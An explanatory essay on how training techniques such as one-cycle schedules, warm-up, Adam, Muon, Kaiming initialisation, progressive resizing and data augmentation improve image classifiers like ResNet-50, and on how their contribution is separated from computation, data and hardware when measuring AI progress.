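# How training technique improves image classifiers, and how its share of AI progress is measured

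## What training technique is, and how it differs from data, computation and architecture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "golden retriever". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example pictures rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training technique covers the choices about how a network learns from those examples, including the starting values of its adjustable numbers, how much those numbers change after each error, and how the pictures vary from one showing to the next.

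Training choices can affect accuracy considerably. PyTorch's *resnet50*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, lists two trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network from 2015. Both have the same layers and need the same arithmetic per picture, but one classifies 76.13% of test pictures correctly and the other 80.858%, which is about a fifth fewer mistakes. PyTorch attributes the improvement to a new training recipe. However, a recipe can also run for longer, and then part of the gain comes from extra computation. Most of the difficulty in this subject is separating the effect of technique from the effect of computation.

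Much of the popular case for technique comes from fast.ai, a teaching and research group that Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded and that Howard (2016) announced in *Launching fast.ai*. *About fast.ai* describes a free online course, a software library and a textbook, all meant to open the field to people without famous employers or large machines. After the group did well in a speed contest, Howard (2018) concluded in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* that algorithmic creativity matters more than raw hardware performance. The entries combined new training methods with eight processors, faster low-precision arithmetic and cheap rented machines, so it is unclear from the contest times alone whether he was right.

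AI forecasters also want to separate technique from data and computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, attribute AI progress to three factors: algorithmic innovation, data and computation. They argue that governments and companies need measurements of each to decide what to fund. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to publish how much computation they use, partly so that outsiders can tell how much improvement came from scale and how much from new algorithms. The distinction affects forecasts because progress that depends on spending slows when budgets stop growing, while progress in technique continues on the chips people already own. Better technique also gradually weakens any regulation based on computation.

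### From random weights to a working classifier

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million of them. The weights start out random. For each picture, the network produces a probability for every class, and a formula called the loss turns those probabilities into a single number that measures how wrong the answer was. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

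Training means lowering that number. Calculus gives, for each weight, a gradient: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can grow. Most recipes change the learning rate during training.

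Computing the gradient over a million pictures before every step would be wasteful, so practitioners average it over a small random batch. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They used batches of 256 pictures and a starting learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten whenever the error stopped falling. Their training set, ImageNet, has 1,281,167 pictures, so one pass through it, called an epoch, takes about 5,000 steps. The common 90-epoch run takes about 450,000.

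A network this large can also memorise its training pictures, so that its loss on them keeps falling while its errors on unfamiliar pictures rise. This is called overfitting. Researchers therefore split their pictures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to guide their own choices, such as the learning rate. The test set is "reserved for the final estimate", according to ESIEE Paris' *Transfer Learning*.

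ImageNet research often breaks this rule. The 100,000 official test pictures can be scored only through a server, so most papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation pictures. A team that tries many recipes and publishes the best score has partly fitted its recipe to those pictures. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) reduced this risk by holding back 2% of the training set for tuning. Scores also vary by chance. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) ran one recipe with 100 different random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in validation accuracy, so a lead of 0.1 points from a single run is very weak evidence of a better recipe.

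### The picture collections

Five datasets recur in the evidence.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Classes | Picture size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test | 1,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 32 × 32, colour |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 kinds of clothing and accessories | 28 × 28, grey |
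| Imagenette | about 9,500 | about 3,900 | 10 easy ImageNet classes | full size, or shorter side of 320 or 160 |
| Imagewoof | 9,025 | 3,929 | 10 dog breeds from ImageNet | as Imagenette |

fast.ai created Imagenette and Imagewoof. In the documentation for *Imagenette*, Howard explains that he wanted a quick first check on new ideas because most fail and testing them on ImageNet takes so long. Imagewoof is nearly the same size, according to the counts in Ultralytics' *ImageWoof Dataset*, but its classes, such as Border terrier and Australian terrier, are much harder to tell apart than Imagenette's, such as church and parachute. Small held-out sets make results less stable. Howard warns of swings of about one percentage point between identical Imagenette runs, roughly ten times the spread that Wightman and colleagues measured on ImageNet. In the fast.ai course, *Accelerated SGD & ResNets*,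 a lesson on optimisers and network design, links to a student challenge on Fashion-MNIST.

### Five inputs to a result

Wightman and colleagues write the accuracy of a model as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training setting and N the noise of measurement, including the flattering effect of picking the best of many attempts. Their formula suits a study that holds the dataset fixed. It puts the number of epochs inside T, however, and so files extra computation under training. Comparing results across years and budgets takes a finer division:

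- Data: the photographs and their labels.
- Computation: the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).
- Hardware and its software: how many of those operations a machine completes per second, and at what price.
- Architecture: the layout of the network's layers and connections.
- Training technique: the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser (the exact rule for turning gradients into steps), the loss, the augmentation and the starting weights.

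Forecasters use the term "algorithmic progress" for advances in both architecture and training technique, which are hard to separate completely. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best training recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, so comparing two architectures under the same recipe can still favour one of them. Their 600-epoch recipe beat their 300-epoch recipe on ResNet-50 but did worse than it on ViT-B, which has a quite different design.

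### Counting the computation

The standard rule for a training run is short:

training FLOP = forward-pass FLOP per picture × 3 × epochs × training pictures

The forward pass calculates class probabilities from a picture. The backward pass then calculates the gradients, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes about twice as much arithmetic. Each layer needs one gradient for its own weights and another for its inputs, which the previous layer uses to calculate its own gradients. Each of the two takes roughly as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so both passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

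For ResNet-50, PyTorch lists 4.09 "GFLOPS" per picture. The label misleads. *ResRep* (2020), a paper on shrinking networks, states that this figure counts multiply-adds, and one multiply-add is two operations, so the forward pass takes 8.18 billion FLOP. A 90-epoch run on ImageNet then comes to

8.18 × 10⁹ × 3 × 90 × 1,281,167 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A layer-by-layer count gives a similar total. *AIPerf* (2020), a proposed benchmark for supercomputers, puts ResNet-50 at 7.81 billion FLOP per image for the forward pass and 15.2 billion, or 1.95 times as many, for the backward pass. The same 90 epochs would then take about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. PyTorch's version of the network uses slightly more computation because it shrinks the image one convolution later than the original design.

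Published FLOP counts can still be off by a factor of two. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) applies the times-three rule and notes that its reported FLOP, following convention, are about half the true number. The ratio between two runs is the same under either convention, provided that both runs use the same one. Epoch AI calls the times-three rule a heuristic because the backward pass can take as little computation as the forward pass when the first layer accounts for most of a network's computation. That layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to.

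### Cases on the border

Augmentation means altering the training pictures, for instance by flipping or cropping them, so that the network rarely sees exactly the same image twice. It counts as technique because the collection of photographs and the FLOP count stay the same. However, augmentation is often used with longer training runs. Howard notes that mixup, an augmentation that blends two pictures into one, tends to help on Imagenette only in runs of about 80 epochs or more, so a reported gain from mixup may also depend on a good deal of extra computation.

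Training computation grows in proportion to the number of epochs, so 600 epochs take 6.7 times as much as 90. More computation alone may not improve accuracy. When Bello and colleagues lengthened the training of ResNet-200, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, from 90 to 350 epochs, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network overfitted. Longer training improved accuracy only after they added regularisation, the family of methods that discourage memorising. The regularisation and the extra epochs produced that gain jointly, so any division of it between them is partly a convention.

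Higher resolution also raises computation, since the arithmetic grows with the number of pixels. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a3_in1k* gives 2.1 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50 on pictures 160 pixels wide, compared with the 4.09 billion at 224. Data is usually counted in pictures, so higher resolution does not add data by that measure, though one could argue that a sharper picture is more data. Deciding when to use small or large pictures is technique, and a good decision saves computation.

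Transfer learning adds both data and computation, and both are easy to overlook. The practitioner starts from a pretrained network, which TensorFlow's *Transfer learning and fine-tuning* defines as a saved network that someone previously trained on a large dataset. The practitioner then either trains only a new final layer for the new classes or gently adjusts all the weights, which is called fine-tuning. With this method, a beginner in fast.ai's first lessons can get a good classifier of pets or birds within minutes. Suppose a student fine-tunes the whole of ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures for three epochs. The counting rule gives about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly 1/38,000 of the computation in the ImageNet run that produced the starting weights. The student also benefits from the 1.28 million labelled photographs used in that run. Transfer learning is an excellent way to build a classifier, but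 its results are poor evidence about training technique, so the Imagenette leaderboard's rules require entrants to start from random weights.

In distillation, a small student network trains to match the class probabilities that a large, already trained teacher network gives each picture, as well as, or instead of, the plain labels. The matching method is technique, but the teacher's training took computation, and sometimes photographs that the student never had. The student's own FLOP count includes neither. Wightman and colleagues exclude both distillation and extra data from their ResNet-50 comparison to keep the result clean. A teacher can also label new photographs. Bello and colleagues reached 86.2% on ImageNet using 130 million pictures labelled this way, a method they class under additional training data.

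Faster code for graphics processors (GPUs) belongs with hardware because it shortens a training run without changing the number of operations. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports a 90-epoch run of ResNet-50 that took 20 minutes on 2,048 Intel processors, compared with an hour for Facebook's run on 256 GPUs. Both runs used about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The faster run also depended on technique, because spreading the work over so many processors required batches of 32,000 pictures, and the paper's team had to adapt the learning rate to maintain accuracy.

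Training hours are a poor measure of the number of operations performed. The shortest recipe of Wightman and colleagues trains for 100 epochs on 160-pixel images, which requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It took 15 hours on four V100 GPUs. At the peak speed that Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses for that chip, 125 trillion operations per second, the four GPUs could have performed about 17 times as many operations in that time. Better code might have cut the hours several-fold without changing the recipe.

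### Two ways to state a gain

Better technique can raise accuracy for a fixed budget or reduce the budget needed for a fixed accuracy. The same short recipe is an example of the first. With the same data and architecture, and a little under three-fifths of the computation of the standard 90-epoch run, it brings ResNet-50 to 78.1% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for PyTorch's standard recipe. The two-point gain therefore cannot come from extra resources.

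Hernandez and Brown prefer to measure progress by how much computation a method needs to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in the field. A method that needs half as much computation as another counts as twice as good. They object to measuring progress in accuracy points because equal gains are not equally hard. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly every remaining error, while going from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half.

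*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the measured saving in computation depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the fixed target. An old method can reach an easy target with modest extra computation, so newer methods look only slightly better. If the target is so hard that the old method might never reach it, the saving grows without limit. A figure for the saving therefore means little unless it is reported with the target accuracy.

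The budget also needs a unit. Hernandez and Brown note that a budget in dollars mixes the effect of better algorithms with those of better chips, falling cloud prices and fuller use of the hardware. A budget in hours removes only the effect of prices. Only a budget in FLOP removes the effect of the hardware, and even that count leaves out whatever a pretrained network or a teacher contributed from outside.

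## Methods that make learning faster

A training run takes fewer FLOP if it needs fewer steps or if each step takes less arithmetic. Learning-rate schedules, optimisers and good starting weights reduce the number of steps, and smaller images reduce the arithmetic in each. Half-precision arithmetic doesn't reduce the number of operations, and most of its benefit comes from hardware.

### The learning-rate finder

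Practitioners used to choose a learning rate by starting many short runs and seeing which ones failed. *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (Smith, 2015) describes a test that needs only one run, in which the learning rate rises steadily over a few epochs. The loss hardly changes while the rate is tiny, then falls, and finally climbs steeply once the steps overshoot. The highest usable rate is just below the one at which the loss starts to climb.

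fast.ai's software library, fastai, has a quicker version. According to its documentation, *Hyperparam schedule*, the function starts at a rate of 0.0000001 and raises it to 10 over 100 batches, or about 20% per batch. It stops early if the loss explodes, and it puts the original weights back afterwards. The user then picks a rate from a plot of loss against learning rate, or lets the library suggest one. The suggestions are rough: in the documentation's toy example, four rules for reading the same plot gave rates from 0.009 to 0.158, a 17-fold range.

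A hundred batches is about 2% of an ImageNet epoch. The learning-rate finder only supplies a sensible rate for the final run. It saves computation by avoiding failed trials, but published FLOP counts usually leave those trials out.

### One-cycle and super-convergence

Smith's next proposal changes two settings during the run, the learning rate and the momentum. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier steps as well as on the current gradient:

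velocity = momentum × old velocity − learning rate × gradient

new weight = old weight + velocity

If the gradient stays the same, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − momentum) times a plain step, which is ten times with the common setting of 0.9. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel. In *Lesson 18*, a transcript of the fast.ai lesson on optimisers, Howard demonstrates the slow, steady movement that momentum speeds up. His spreadsheet fits a line with a true slope of 2 and intercept of 30, starting from 1 for both. After one pass of plain gradient descent, the slope has reached 2.57 but the intercept only 1.06.

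Smith and Topin (2017) described the one-cycle schedule in *Super-Convergence*. The learning rate rises from a low value to an unusually high peak, then falls to several orders of magnitude below its starting value. Momentum moves in the opposite direction. The table shows fastai's default settings for a run of 1,000 steps with a peak of 0.01. Its last column shows an alternative schedule, flat-then-cosine, with the same peak.

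| Step | One-cycle learning rate | One-cycle momentum | Flat-then-cosine learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 125 | 0.0052 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.0075 | 0.875 | 0.01 |
| 750 | 0.0025 | 0.925 | 0.01 |
| 875 | 0.0007 | 0.943 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 0.0000001 |

The one-cycle rate starts at 1/25 of the peak, reaches the peak a quarter of the way through, and ends at 1/100,000 of it. Each phase follows half a cosine wave:

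rate = end + (start − end) × (1 + cos(π × p)) / 2

Here p is the fraction of the phase completed. Smith and Topin used straight lines rather than cosine curves. An older fastai page, *Implementation of the 1cycle policy*, cites only unpublished work for the two-phase cosine version. Under the equations above, the step built up by a steady gradient is proportional to rate/(1 − momentum). Because momentum falls as the learning rate rises, this step grows only about eightfold between the start and the peak, while the learning rate grows 25-fold.

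Smith and Topin offer two reasons why this should work. First, early steps must be small to head in a useful direction, but most of the run then crosses a long, nearly flat valley of the loss, where large steps save time, and the last steps must be small again to settle at the bottom. Second, large steps add noise, which acts as regularisation. When they raised the learning rate from about 0.2 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose while the test loss fell. Training therefore needs less of other kinds of regularisation, especially weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Smith (2018), in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters*, found that a weight decay of 0.0001 or less allowed learning rates up to 3, while 0.001 did not.

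"Super-convergence" is their name for training about ten times faster than usual. A 56-layer ResNet reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 steps, compared with 91.2% after 80,000 steps on a conventional schedule that cuts the learning rate by a factor of ten at each plateau. Other networks gained less. A DenseNet, which has many more connections between layers, reached 92.8% in 150 epochs, about 2.7 times faster than the 400 epochs it needed to reach 92.7% with conventional training. The largest accuracy gap, 80.6% against 71.4%, came from training on only 10,000 pictures, but the conventional run became unstable, so its low score partly reflects a badly chosen learning rate.

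The evidence that very high learning rates speed up training is weak on ImageNet. Smith and Topin trained ResNet-50 to 67.6% accuracy in 20 epochs, compared with 63.7% in their own longer, conventional run. But PyTorch's standard recipe gets 76.1%, so their baseline was poor. Howard's team also tried very high learning rates when fast.ai entered its first speed contest, and could not reach the required 93% top-5 accuracy with them.

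It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the cycle itself. In Smith's 2018 tests on the 56-layer ResNet, cycling the momentum between 0.95 and 0.8 gave 92.0% accuracy, and holding it at 0.95 gave 92.1%. Smith presents the cycling mainly as a way to keep training stable at high learning rates. With momentum still at 0.95, a constant learning rate of 0.1 gave only 88.8%, but that comparison mostly shows that the rate has to come down at some point. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reaches a similar view from theory. In its simulations, once the peak rate is fully tuned, the best schedule is a straight-line decline over the whole run.

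One-cycle is most useful for saving computation in short runs, particularly on small datasets. It can give higher accuracy than a poorly tuned schedule, but these experiments do not show that it beats a well-tuned one in a long run.

### Warm-up

Many recipes keep a short version of the rising phase, called warm-up, in which the learning rate grows in a straight line from zero:

rate at step t = peak rate × t / number of warm-up steps

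*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is about language models, gives 1–5% of the run as typical for training from scratch. In a 90-epoch ImageNet run, that would be about one to four and a half epochs.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, make a good case that warmup helps because of how sharply the loss curves. The usual explanation had been that early gradients are unreliable. For a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by (1 − learning rate × λ). If the learning rate is above 2/λ, the distance grows with every step, so a curvature of 20 limits the rate to 0.1.

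A real network can recover when the learning rate goes slightly over the limit. The loss jumps, and the weights move into a region of lower curvature, where training is stable again at the higher rate. Warm-up raises the rate gradually, so this happens in small steps. Across several kinds of network, including ResNets and transformers, Kalra and Barkeshli found that nearly all of warm-up's benefit came from allowing a higher peak rate. Lengthening the warm-up at a fixed peak added very little.

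Warm-up can improve both training speed and final accuracy, but only indirectly, by allowing a higher learning rate. It helps little when a network's starting weights already put it in a flat region of the loss, which tends to happen when its initial outputs are small.

### Flat-then-cosine

The flat-then-cosine schedule holds the learning rate constant for the first half to three-quarters of the run, with no initial rise, then lowers it to nearly zero along a half cosine. A fast.ai forum thread, *How we beat the 5 epoch ImageWoof leaderboard score*, credits the idea to a member, grankin. Members had found that one-cycle worked well with Adam, a popular optimiser, but that its rising and falling learning rate worsened results with newer optimisers.

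There is little evidence for it. In another thread, *Meet Ranger*, a member reports a 2% improvement over Adam with one-cycle across five runs of five epochs on Imagewoof. That test changed both the optimiser and the schedule, so it cannot show which one caused the improvement. Another member pointed out that a five-epoch test also cannot distinguish a method that learns faster from one that ends up more accurate.

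Language-model developers have since adopted a very similar schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the emerging standard for pretraining. It adds a short warm-up and lowers the learning rate only in the last 10–20% of the run. A cosine or one-cycle schedule requires a team to choose the length of the run in advance. With warmup-stable-decay, the team can save the network at any point in the flat phase and either continue or begin the final decline, which saves computation when the team does not know how long to train.

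### Adam, AdamW and Lookahead

SGD with momentum, the method in the equations above, uses one learning rate for all weights. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, meaning gradient descent on random batches.) Adam gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradients and a second running average s of their squares, and then takes the step

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / √s

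plus small corrections for the first steps and against division by zero. Two weights with steady gradients of 100 and 0.01 therefore move equally far. In Howard's spreadsheet Adam got close to the right slope and intercept within ten epochs. It then bounced back and forth around the answer until Howard lowered the learning rate, which is a neat small example of why schedules end low.

AdamW changes how weight decay enters. If the decay is simply part of the gradient, Adam divides it by √s too, and weights with large gradients hardly shrink. AdamW applies it separately:

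new weight = old weight − learning rate × (m / √s + decay × old weight)

AdamW is the usual choice for vision transformers, image networks that replace most convolutions with a mechanism called attention. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 also train well with plain SGD and momentum, which fast.ai used for its fastest ImageNet entry. Adam-type methods mainly reduce the number of training steps and the amount of tuning needed. One contributor to the ImageWoof thread says SGD often ends up outperforming other optimizers if the run is long enough.

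Lookahead wraps around any of these optimisers. It keeps a second, slow copy of the weights. The ordinary optimiser takes five or six steps, and then the slow copy moves halfway towards the result:

slow weight = slow weight + ½ × (fast weight − slow weight)

Lookahead then restarts the fast weights from the midpoint between the slow and fast copies. If the optimiser has moved to worse weights, this undoes half the move, and the averaging also damps oscillation. The extra arithmetic is negligible, though the second copy takes memory. fast.ai's students combined Lookahead with RAdam, a version of Adam with built-in warm-up, as Ranger, so their results don't show what Lookahead adds by itself. RAdam's premise is that early steps are dangerous because the optimiser has seen too few images. This looks doubtful, because Kalra and Barkeshli found the same early instability even with very large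 batches, and attribute it to high curvature.

### Muon

Muon is a larger change because it uses the matrix structure of a layer's weights, which Adam treats as a list of separate numbers. Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024 for a contest in training small language models.

Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In the gradients of vision transformers, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Vision Transformers*, found strengths that differed by factors of 100 to 10,000, so an ordinary update mostly follows a few strong directions. Muon keeps all the directions and makes their strengths roughly equal. If the momentum matrix M factors into U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, the step is

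new W = old W − learning rate × U Vᵀ

Calculating this factorisation exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. In a simple version, each round turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Muon typically uses five rounds of a longer formula, described in *NorMuon* (2025). Polar Express, a later refinement, picks the best coefficients for each round. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW usually updates the remaining weights.

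Muon has done better than most challengers to Adam. A mathematician in Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* describes those challengers as a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". In *Muon*, Jordan and colleagues (2024) claimed over 30% higher sample efficiency, which would mean reaching the same result with at least 23% less data. By 2026 developers had used Muon for large language models, including the Kimi K2 line and a model from DeepSeek. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon is roughly twice as efficient as AdamW in pretraining, but found only a narrow advantage in its own fine-tuning tests. Muon needed a learning rate about a third of AdamW's, and its results worsened quickly at higher rates.

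For image classifiers, the results depend on architecture, recipe and length of training. Southworth and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With heavy augmentation, Muon reached 81.2% and AdamW 66.2%. Without it, they reached 68.2% and 59.5%. Heavy augmentation therefore widened Muon's lead from about 9 points to 15, so the optimiser alone doesn't account for the whole 15 points. Southworth and colleagues also report smaller gains on convolutional networks.

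In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to above 52% accuracy in one ImageNet epoch, compared with 30.47% for SGD. The lead shrank in longer runs as the network's capacity became the limit, as one would expect from a method that mainly saves computation.

Muon works on convolutions, but the standard explanation of why it works does not fully apply to them. Standard Muon flattens a convolution's four-dimensional block of weights into a matrix and equalises the strengths of that matrix. This does not equalise the strengths of the convolution itself. Boissin and colleagues built a version that does, but it performed about the same as standard Muon, and pushing it closer to exact equality sometimes made training worse.

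The usual FLOP rule counts only the forward and backward passes, so it leaves out Muon's extra arithmetic. Reducing arithmetic also does not always save time. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Muon with Nesterov Momentum* (2026), a randomised shortcut cut the optimiser's operations per step by about 45% and kept nearly the same accuracy, but made the run about 45% slower.

### The scale of the starting weights

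Each value in a layer is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights are random with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared size of that sum is n × σ² times that of the inputs. An activation function then transforms the sum. The most common, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, which halves the average square. To keep signals the same size from layer to layer, the starting variance must cancel that halving:

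σ² = 2 / n

This rule is known as Kaiming initialisation, after Kaiming He, the first author of the ResNet paper. With no activation function, the right value would be 1/n. Using 1/n with ReLU halves the average square at every layer, so it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. Using 4/n makes it grow by the same factor. A plain deep network hardly learns in either case.

Small mismatches between the initial weights and the activation function are harmless. For example, Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number, often 0.01, instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does, and this changes the ideal variance of the initial weights by only 0.01%. fast.ai students who suspected this mismatch in their Imagewoof code retested it and found no clear difference.

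Modern networks also tolerate larger errors because most use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values to a standard mean and spread during training. *Lesson 18* explains another trick, which works in ResNets. Each block adds its output to its input, so if a scaling factor inside the block starts at zero, the block initially passes its input through almost unchanged. A deep network then starts out behaving like a shallow one. Howard argues that people often need warm-up and batch normalisation only because they initialised their networks poorly, and mentions a 2019 paper in which networks of 10,000 layers were trained without batch normalisation.

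Good initialisation requires no extra FLOP. It can determine whether a very deep network trains at all, but it probably does little for final accuracy if the network already uses batch normalisation.

### Progressive resizing

Progressive resizing starts training on small pictures and moves to larger ones. In fast.ai's first ImageNet contest entry, Howard began at 128 × 128 pixels instead of the usual 224 × 224, and finished at 288 × 288. He reasoned that a network can learn the general look of cats and dogs from small pictures and needs detail only later, to tell breeds apart.

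The saving follows from the pixel counts. A 128-pixel square has 16,384 pixels and a 224-pixel square has 50,176, so an early epoch takes about a third of the arithmetic. The 288-pixel pictures have 82,944, which makes a final epoch 1.65 times as expensive as usual. Suppose a 30-epoch run spends 15 epochs at 128 pixels, 12 at 224 and 3 at 288. Its cost in ordinary epochs is

15 × 0.327 + 12 × 1 + 3 × 1.65 ≈ 21.9

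a saving of 27%.

A convolutional network can switch between picture sizes because its filters slide across a picture of any size, but its final layer takes a fixed number of inputs. In ResNet-50, that number is 2,048. The earlier layers turn a 224-pixel picture into 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 values, and a 128-pixel picture into 2,048 grids of 4 × 4. Adaptive pooling averages each grid to a single number, so the final layer receives 2,048 numbers in both cases. Howard complained in 2018 that PyTorch's official models still used a fixed-size pooling layer.

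Howard claims that the method improves both speed and accuracy, and that varying the image size reduces overfitting. It certainly saves FLOP, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge because his contest entries changed many things at once, and the larger final images might explain much of any gain. The method is also poorly suited to some tasks, because shrinking an image can remove the details that separate two classes.

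Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, also used larger batches in some of the middle epochs. This made better use of the processors' memory and reduced network delays, so it saved time without reducing FLOP per picture.

### Training and testing at different sizes

In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), known as FixRes, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues noticed that standard augmentation makes objects look larger in training than in testing. In training, the software cuts out a random part of the photograph and scales it to a 224-pixel square. In testing, it usually scales the whole photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cuts out the central 224-pixel square. If a training crop covers half the area of a square photograph, a dog in it appears about 24% larger than in the test version.

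Testing on larger pictures makes objects appear about the same size as they did in training. It also changes the statistics of the values inside the network, so FixRes briefly fine-tunes the network's last layers at the new size. With this method, ResNet-50 reached 77.1% accuracy after training on 128-pixel pictures and 79.8% after training on 224-pixel ones.

FixRes can raise accuracy with little extra training, or reach the same accuracy with less training computation. However, each prediction then takes more computation because the pictures are larger. For a classifier that will label billions of pictures, this extra computation could easily outweigh the saving in training. A fair comparison of recipes has to state the picture sizes used in both training and testing. The short recipe of Wightman and colleagues, for instance, uses 160 pixels for training and 224 for testing.

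A change in how a network is tested can shorten training without making the network learn faster. Howard reports reaching the 93% contest target in 23% less time after he began testing on whole rectangular pictures instead of their central squares. The network scored better at each stage, so training could stop earlier.

### Half precision

Half precision stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the memory they need. NVIDIA's Volta chips, which fast.ai used in 2018, had units called tensor cores that worked only with 16-bit numbers. The number of operations stays the same, so the speed-up comes mainly from the hardware and disappears on chips without tensor cores.

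Training in half precision, which uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, takes less time and gives about the same accuracy if done properly. The smallest positive number in half precision is about 0.00000006, and smaller gradients become zero, so practitioners multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards. They also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because half-precision numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart and rounding would erase many updates.

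## Methods that get more out of the same images

ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every training picture in ImageNet, which gives it ample capacity to memorise the pictures. Regularisation makes memorising harder, and teams rely on it when they cannot get more photographs. Some methods alter the pictures or their labels, and others interfere with the network itself. Nearly all add very little arithmetic to a training step, but many help only in longer runs.

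### Flips, crops and erased patches

A horizontal flip mirrors each picture with a probability of one half, although some speed-contest entries alternate instead of choosing at random. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tong He et al., 2018) describes the usual random crop for ImageNet, which covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph. An 8% crop can miss the object, which makes the label wrong. On CIFAR-10, the software pads each picture with 4 pixels on every side and cuts out a 32-pixel square. The square has 81 possible positions, so flips bring the total to 162 versions of each picture.

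Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, added a third alteration. With a probability of one half, their method overwrites a random rectangle, covering 2% to 40% of the picture, with random values. The network then has to recognise objects that are partly hidden. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each combination:

| Augmentation | Test error |
|---|---|
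| None | 11.31% |
| Erasing only | 10.13% |
| Flips only | 8.30% |
| Crops only | 6.33% |
| Flips and crops | 5.17% |
| Flips, crops and erasing | 4.31% |

Flips and crops together remove more than half of the errors, and erasing removes another sixth of what is left.

Later results for erasing are mixed. Cutout, a similar method, blanks out a square of fixed size. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) found in *CutMix* that Cutout lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 23.68% to 22.93%, but did not improve a stronger network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. fast.ai still teaches random erasing in *Accelerated SGD & ResNets*, the lesson with the Fashion-MNIST challenge. This is a reasonable choice, since random erasing lowered the error of Zhong and colleagues' best network on that dataset from 4.01% to 3.65%.

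### RandAugment

By 2018 researchers were using automated searches to find good combinations of image alterations. The best known, AutoAugment, chose among roughly 10³² possible policies. One such search, for an object-detection task, took about 15,000 GPU hours. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search with two numbers, N and M. For each picture, the software picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at strength M. The list includes rotating, shearing, shifting, changing the contrast and leaving the picture unchanged. With N = 2 there are 14², or 196, possible sequences.

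RandAugment raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same as AutoAugment. In tests with a small network on CIFAR-10, adding rotation to a random selection of operations raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, but adding posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.3 points.

Larger networks needed stronger distortion. Larger training sets did too, which is surprising because small sets are easier to memorise. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion obscures the little signal in a small set. A distortion strength tuned on a small subset may be too weak for the full dataset.

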